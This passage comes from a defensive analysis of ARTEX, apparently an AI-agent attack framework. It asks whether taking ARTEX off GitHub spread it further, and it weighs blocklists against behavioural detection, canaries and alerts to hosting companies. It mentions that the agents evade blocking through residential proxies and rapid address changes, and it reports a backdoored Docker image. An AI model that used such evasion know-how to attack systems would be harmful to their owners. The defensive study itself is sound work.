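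The figure of 1,600 is 19% of 8,427 and assumes that consoles with unreadable titles had the same mix of languages as the rest. That assumption may be wrong, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. English consoles would make up most of the 7,596 only if about a third of all consoles had unreadable titles and every one of those was English.

On the simpler assumption, English consoles make up about 21% of the addresses first seen after the removal. The other 6,000 or so addresses appeared at a rate of about 890 a week, six times the September average. Most of the growth therefore came from Chinese builds, whose users must have already had a saved copy or found one of the Chinese forks.

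Subtracting the possible bulk installations as well leaves about 2,600 addresses, or 390 a week. That is less than three times the September average, and slightly below the 450 a week that the steady increase in the table would have produced. Ordinary users of the Chinese version may therefore have continued an existing trend, though this is far from certain. The subtraction biases the comparison towards that result, because the September figure may still include some of the bulk servers.

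The translation is also the most plausible way the removal could have backfired. If the translator published it because the original was gone, the removal led to the consoles that run the translation. But CrowdStrike's report the day before had given English speakers a reason to want ARTEX, and a translator using a language model could have finished the work in hours. The translator could equally have started in September. Even if the removal prompted the translation, many of the people who installed it might otherwise have installed the Chinese version.

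### The people who kept distributing it

Cox (2026) writes in *I'm not going to remove the repository* that several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. Cox asked them why, and what they thought of requests to take it down. The title quotes one of their answers. The title of Cox's longer article, "The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere", presumably quotes another, whose reasoning is that deleting one more copy would change nothing.

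That is roughly true for a person with a little-known copy. It is less convincing for the owner of a copy with thousands of stars, because a popular project is much easier to find through a search engine than a file on a stranger's disk. The argument also holds only while most other distributors act on it by keeping their copies up. If the owners of the ten most popular copies all withdrew them, a determined attacker would still get ARTEX, but a curious beginner might not bother.

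A copy of ARTEX would count as an effect of the removal only if someone uploaded it because the original had disappeared. A fork made in August would not count, and its owner's refusal to delete it doesn't show that the removal backfired.

GitHub can remove many copies of a project at once. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a copyright notice about four files in a program that unlocks a gaming app's paid features. GitHub applied the notice to the project's entire fork network, meaning all the forks that GitHub links to the original. The network included more than 100,000 repositories, or project folders. The original project remained online without the four files.

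Autumn-27 withdrew only one copy of ARTEX. A copyright notice against the others would probably have been weak, since an open-source licence lets people copy the code. GitHub could act under its own rules, but it revised those in 2021 to explicitly allow security tools with both defensive and offensive uses. Even an order covering a whole fork network would miss copies that people had uploaded separately or put on other sites.

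The ARTEX case therefore provides little evidence about whether removing such tools can work in general. Its developer closed only one source, and nobody has tried closing the main alternatives as well.

### CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook, the Chinese security company that bought CyberStrikeAI in late September, took a similar step in November after attackers abused the framework. The company said it had "permanently removed" the project from GitHub and similar sites, The Hacker News reported on November 30.

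Forks outlived the original in both cases, whether the owner was a company with lawyers and a public reputation, as with CyberStrikeAI, or a pseudonymous developer, as with ARTEX.

CyberStrikeAI was also much better known on GitHub before its removal than ARTEX had been. It had more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks, according to The Hacker News, which cites an archived page dated October 10. The original ARTEX had at most about 2,000 stars by then, yet Intezer found far more ARTEX consoles. Stars are evidently a poor guide to the number of exposed installations, even between two tools of the same type.

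ThreatBook cited concern about abuse when it removed CyberStrikeAI, but it also had a commercial reason. It had just bought the product and may have wanted to stop giving it away. The concern about abuse could still be sincere, but the removal was not purely a response to attacks.

The Hacker News also cites the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre, which said the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had "almost doubled" since October. If tools that nobody removed were growing at a similar rate, some of ARTEX's growth would have happened without the removal. But ARTEX made up about 70% of the exposed attack frameworks in Shadowserver's November data. If the Swiss agency was counting the same kind of tool, much of the doubling came from ARTEX, and the figure isn't an independent comparison.

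### Effects a console count would miss

The removal could have done some good even if all 7,596 consoles were new installations. Autumn-27 knew the program best and has said there will be no more updates. A framework like ARTEX needs regular repairs because the tools it runs and the services that supply its language models keep changing. An abandoned copy may work less well every month, but a scan for exposed consoles would not show the decline.

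The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams found ways for a system under attack to run code inside ARTEX's container, the isolated environment that also holds the operator's credentials. An attacker who points an unpatched copy at a well-prepared target therefore risks being hacked, as does an authorised tester, who also puts clients' data at risk.

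Fork maintainers can write their own fixes, and a popular fork may end up better maintained than the original. To help show whether this is happening, Intezer could check the crawl data for the share of consoles that still had the last official version's script files in late November. A high share would suggest that the end of official updates was affecting many users, while a steady stream of new builds would suggest that other programmers had taken over.

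Casual use is harder to measure. Some people who read about ARTEX in October will have followed a link to the original page, found it gone and lost interest. They never installed a console, so they are missing from the count, and nobody can tell how many there were. Plenty of people plainly found another copy, since the translation has 18,500 stars, but that figure can't be used to estimate how many gave up.

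Removing the official version also makes a clean copy harder to get. When ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI, it warned users to question the "safety and reliability" of forks. The same Hacker News article links to a November report on a backdoored Docker image for ARTEX, a ready-to-run package that gives someone else hidden access. Such copies may deter some criminals and infect others. They also endanger testers and students who would have used the official version.

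### Comparisons that would isolate the effect

Autumn-27 may have had the most useful record, because GitHub shows a project's owner how many people visited the page and downloaded the code on each of the previous 14 days. Downloads are a closer measure of installations than forks are. A jump on October 7, before the removal, would suggest that CrowdStrike's report was the cause. The translation's owner has the same kind of data for a later period.

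Researchers could also compare ARTEX with a framework that made the news for its use in attacks but stayed on GitHub. Suppose new consoles for that framework tripled after the first major report, while ARTEX's rose eightfold. Publicity alone would explain a threefold rise, and at most the remaining factor of about 2.7 could be due to the removal. That estimate would probably still be too high, because ARTEX had more press coverage and a new translation. The comparison would also need to count each bulk installation once, or a single buyer could distort the result.

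CyberStrikeAI may offer a better test than ARTEX, because attackers' use of it was in the news for weeks before ThreatBook withdrew the code. Intezer has already searched for CyberStrikeAI consoles from June 1 to November 24, which provides data from before the removal. Running the same search into early 2027 would show whether new consoles became more or less common afterwards. Although ThreatBook's announcement was itself news and one tool is a small sample, a surge in December on the scale of ARTEX's in October, with no new report of a major attack to explain it, would be much stronger evidence that removing a tool's code makes it spread than anything in the ARTEX count.

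## What the console addresses are worth to defenders

When a new attack tool makes headlines, most security teams want addresses, domains and file hashes to load into their firewalls by the end of the week, according to The Hacker News. With a list of ARTEX consoles, a firewall can refuse any connection from the listed addresses. How much protection this gives depends on whether attacks come from those addresses and how long the list stays accurate.

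### The console and the source of an attack

An ARTEX attack can pass through several machines. The operator opens the console in a browser, and the agents run their tools on the console's server or on another one. The traffic may then go through a proxy, a machine that replaces the sender's address with its own. The victim's logs contain only the last address in the chain, so blocking the console's address stops the attack only if it is the last one.

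A beginner who runs everything on one rented server will usually attack from the console's own address. But Cisco Talos lists residential proxies among the services that frameworks of this kind use. These proxies send traffic through home internet connections, so a firewall would have to block ordinary households to stop it. The FBI describes attackers who used a supplier's stolen credentials to enter a customer's systems over a trusted link, which the customer can hardly block without cutting off the supplier. ReversingLabs also found that the agents can replace a blocked address within minutes.

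Nobody has published the share of ARTEX attacks that come from a console's own address. If that share were half, and scanners could find half of all attackers' consoles, blocking every address on a perfectly current list would stop at most a quarter of the attacks. This assumes that whether scanners can find a console is unrelated to whether its attacks come from its own address.

Blocking outgoing connections may sometimes be more useful. Some operators run ARTEX alongside control software that often makes compromised machines contact the attacker's server. If both programs run on the same server, blocking its address can cut the attacker off from a machine that is already compromised.

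### How quickly a list goes out of date

If a company lists 1,000 consoles, each on the day it is first seen, about 500 will be unreachable after 8 days, the published median. The last column of the table corrects for consoles still running when Intezer's data ended.

| Days after listing | Still reachable, from the published figures | Still reachable, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
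| 8 | 500 | about 590 |
| 30 | about 170 | about 410 |

Most of the list is out of date within a month. Blocking an address after its console becomes unreachable can still help, because the operator may only have put the console behind a firewall and kept attacking from the same server.

About half the addresses in a list of all 8,427 would have been out of date from the start. Only about 4,200 of them showed a console in the final week of Intezer's data, which ended ten days before The Hacker News published the count.

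A list drawn from a snapshot should stay accurate longer, because long-lived consoles are more likely to be online on the day of the scan. Suppose that every day 10 new consoles appear that will run for 2 days, and another 10 that will run for 40 days. On any one day, about 20 of the short-lived consoles and 400 of the long-lived ones are online. The table scales both lists to 1,000 addresses.

| List | Consoles that run for 2 days | Consoles that run for 40 days | Still reachable after 8 days |
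|---|---|---|---|
| Each console on the day it appears | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Snapshot of one day | 48 | 952 | 762 |

The snapshot loses some of its long-lived consoles too, because many were already weeks old when the scanner recorded them.

This advantage exists only if lifetimes vary a lot. If every console had the same chance of going offline each day, whatever its age, the two lists would shrink at the same rate. ARTEX consoles don't seem to behave that way. With 59% lasting at least 8 days, a constant rate of loss would leave about 14% online at 30 days, but the corrected estimate is about 41%. Consoles that have already lasted a week or so are therefore more likely to stay online, which makes them better choices for a list. Rapid growth reduces the benefit, because a snapshot taken while a thousand consoles a week are appearing will include many new ones.

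### Blocking the next customer

An old entry can also block someone who has nothing to do with ARTEX. When an operator gives up a server, the hosting company can rent its address to another customer, such as a small shop. Networks that use the list will then reject the shop's emails, and the owner may not know why. Even after the publisher deletes the entry, it may remain in other companies' copies of the list.

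In the example of 1,000 new consoles, 400 to 500 addresses could be available to other customers after 8 days, though nobody has measured how many ARTEX addresses hosting companies reassign, or how soon. Publishers can reduce the harm by giving every entry an expiry date and renewing it only if a new scan finds the console still there. A snapshot list also needs expiry dates, because its entries last longer on average but still go out of date.

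### The case for fresh scans

Censys and Intezer draw different conclusions from the problem of stale lists. Censys's *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026) argues that ARTEX exposes the limits of second-hand threat intelligence and that first-party internet scanning is essential. In first-party scanning, the company supplying the data contacts the machines itself instead of passing on someone else's list. Censys sells the results of such scans.

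The accuracy test by Durumeric and colleagues supports part of this argument. The researchers work for Censys, so they have an interest in the result, but the gaps between the databases were very large. A defender who used the least accurate one would mostly block addresses where the machine had changed or gone. Continuous scanning also makes it practical to let blocks expire quickly, which protects the next customer who gets the address.

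But even a fast scanner may list a new console's address too late to protect the first victim. In the same study, Censys took a median of 5.7 hours to find a new server, while the FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The listing could still help later victims if the attacker keeps the address and attacks from it. More frequent scans would not help with proxies or with consoles behind firewalls.

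### The case for watching behaviour

The Hacker News, whose article draws on Intezer's research, advises defenders to look for behaviour that stays the same across forks, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart or an application that grants itself new credentials. It adds that a defence built around the name ARTEX would miss PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and similar frameworks. This advice suits Intezer's business of investigating alerts, just as Lake's advice suits Censys' business.

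The one-second interval may disappear with the next version of the software. An application granting itself new credentials is a more durable sign because it is a way of keeping access to a system, and it should be rare enough to be worth checking whichever tool is responsible.

ReversingLabs' study of 184 operators' builds from 11 forks is the broadest evidence on how the forks behave. Its finding about replacement addresses strengthens the case against blocklists. The study is weaker support for any particular behavioural signal, because The Hacker News doesn't report how many of the 11 forks shared each one.

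Several accounts of real intrusions describe activity that defenders can notice. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, along with unusual text strings and "intent IDs", apparently ARTEX's labels for its tasks. The FBI calls the traffic noisy, citing more than 500 requests in a search for hidden pages on a website and a survey of over 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and computers. In at least one case, security software on the victim's machines blocked the attackers' attempts to reach the servers that control that directory.

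Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) gives a reason to expect existing defences to help. It names six groups that have used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as network reconnaissance and attacks on passwords and web applications. Defenders have looked for these activities for years.

None of these reports would include an ARTEX intrusion that nobody noticed. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* avoids this problem by describing an experiment. Tracebit ran ARTEX 59 times in an Amazon cloud environment containing canaries, which are fake credentials or files that no legitimate user needs. Every run touched at least one canary, and most did so within five minutes.

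ARTEX's miss rate in that environment is probably below 5%, because if it missed the canaries in 5% of runs, 59 successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. But Tracebit sells canaries and chose the test environment. A company that puts its canaries in less obvious places, or faces an operator who directs the agents closely, may get a worse result.

Behavioural detection also produces false alarms, since an administrator's script can easily run 270 commands in an hour. By Intezer's figure, only 59 in every thousand AI-related alerts were worth attention. Canaries produce fewer false alarms because ordinary work should never touch them.

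Defenders can also notice an attack without stopping it. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026), who work for the cloud security vendor Wiz, describe noisy attacks that the right detections can catch, including one they could follow from both sides because the operator's logs had leaked. They also report "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents within a few weeks. Both can be true, because many victims will have had no such detections or will have read the alerts too late.

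Talos warns that the frameworks can work too fast for people to identify an attack, assess it and react in time. It calls containment and a well-tested response plan imperative. Containment means limiting the damage, for example by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account. If an intruder can gain privileged access in three hours, a company can't spend two hours finding out who may switch off a server. Talos also recommends that defenders use AI to respond faster. Its parent company, Cisco, sells security products, but a company can agree in advance who may disconnect what without buying anything.

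For an ordinary company, the evidence favours behavioural detection over blocking consoles. Even a current list of consoles can omit the addresses that attacks come from. This is a bigger weakness than stale lists, which The Hacker News mostly blames but which frequent scanning could largely fix. Shadowserver runs honeypots as well as daily scans, so it could measure the share of ARTEX attacks on its honeypots that come from addresses already on its console list. That share would be a fair estimate of what blocking can achieve against untargeted attacks.

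### Searching old logs

The Hacker News accepts that published addresses are still worth checking against historical logs. An address's age matters much less here, because defenders are checking whether a machine contacted a console while it was at that address.

The search needs the first-seen and last-seen dates as well as the address. Suppose a crawler found a console at an address from October 12 to November 20. A connection on October 20 deserves investigation, but one on December 1 may involve the hosting company's next customer. Starting the search a few days before the first-seen date makes sense because crawlers often find a console only after it has been online for a while.

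Outgoing connections to a console are more worrying than incoming ones. Strangers constantly probe every public website, so an incoming connection from a console may have been one failed attempt among thousands. A company's database server has little reason to contact a rented machine that runs ARTEX, so the company should examine the server if it did.

On the day the count appeared, a company with 90 days of logs could have searched them for the console addresses as far back as September 5, which covers the whole period after the removal. Finding no match would not rule out an attack, because the attacker could have used a proxy or a hidden console.

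### Alerting hosting companies

Alum argues that hosting companies should check their own address space for consoles. An abuse desk, which handles complaints, can do this with one query. Suriq, which published the argument, sells server monitoring, but such a query costs little.

A hosting company can act on the console's server, whichever address the attacks come from. It also has records of who rented each address and when, which greatly reduces the risk of punishing someone who rented the address later. If one customer installed ARTEX on many servers from a template, as may be the case in the two blocks that Censys found, the company could deal with hundreds of consoles in a single inquiry.

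Some of these customers will be authorised testers, so the company should ask for an explanation before it disconnects anyone, unless it already has evidence of an attack. It should also be cautious about wiping a server, because the disk may hold the operator's instructions and a list of victims whom the police could warn. A determined operator can rent another server elsewhere after being disconnected, but that takes time, and the disconnection interrupts any job that is running.

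Alum also suggests that hosting companies check their own servers for the weaknesses that ARTEX looks for, such as administration pages open to the internet. Closing those pages protects the servers whatever address the attack comes from.

### Tracking growth

Growth figures require only the number of consoles on each date, so it doesn't matter if an address changes hands a week later. Constant errors also matter less. If a scanner always misses 30% of consoles, its totals are too low but its growth rate is right.

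The errors stay constant only if the scanner keeps checking the same ports at the same rate, and the researchers add new forks to the search as they appear and report large batches separately.

Daily snapshots of several frameworks are more useful to defenders than a running total for ARTEX alone. If ARTEX lost 500 consoles in a month while another framework gained 500, operators might be switching, and security teams would know which framework to test their defences against next.
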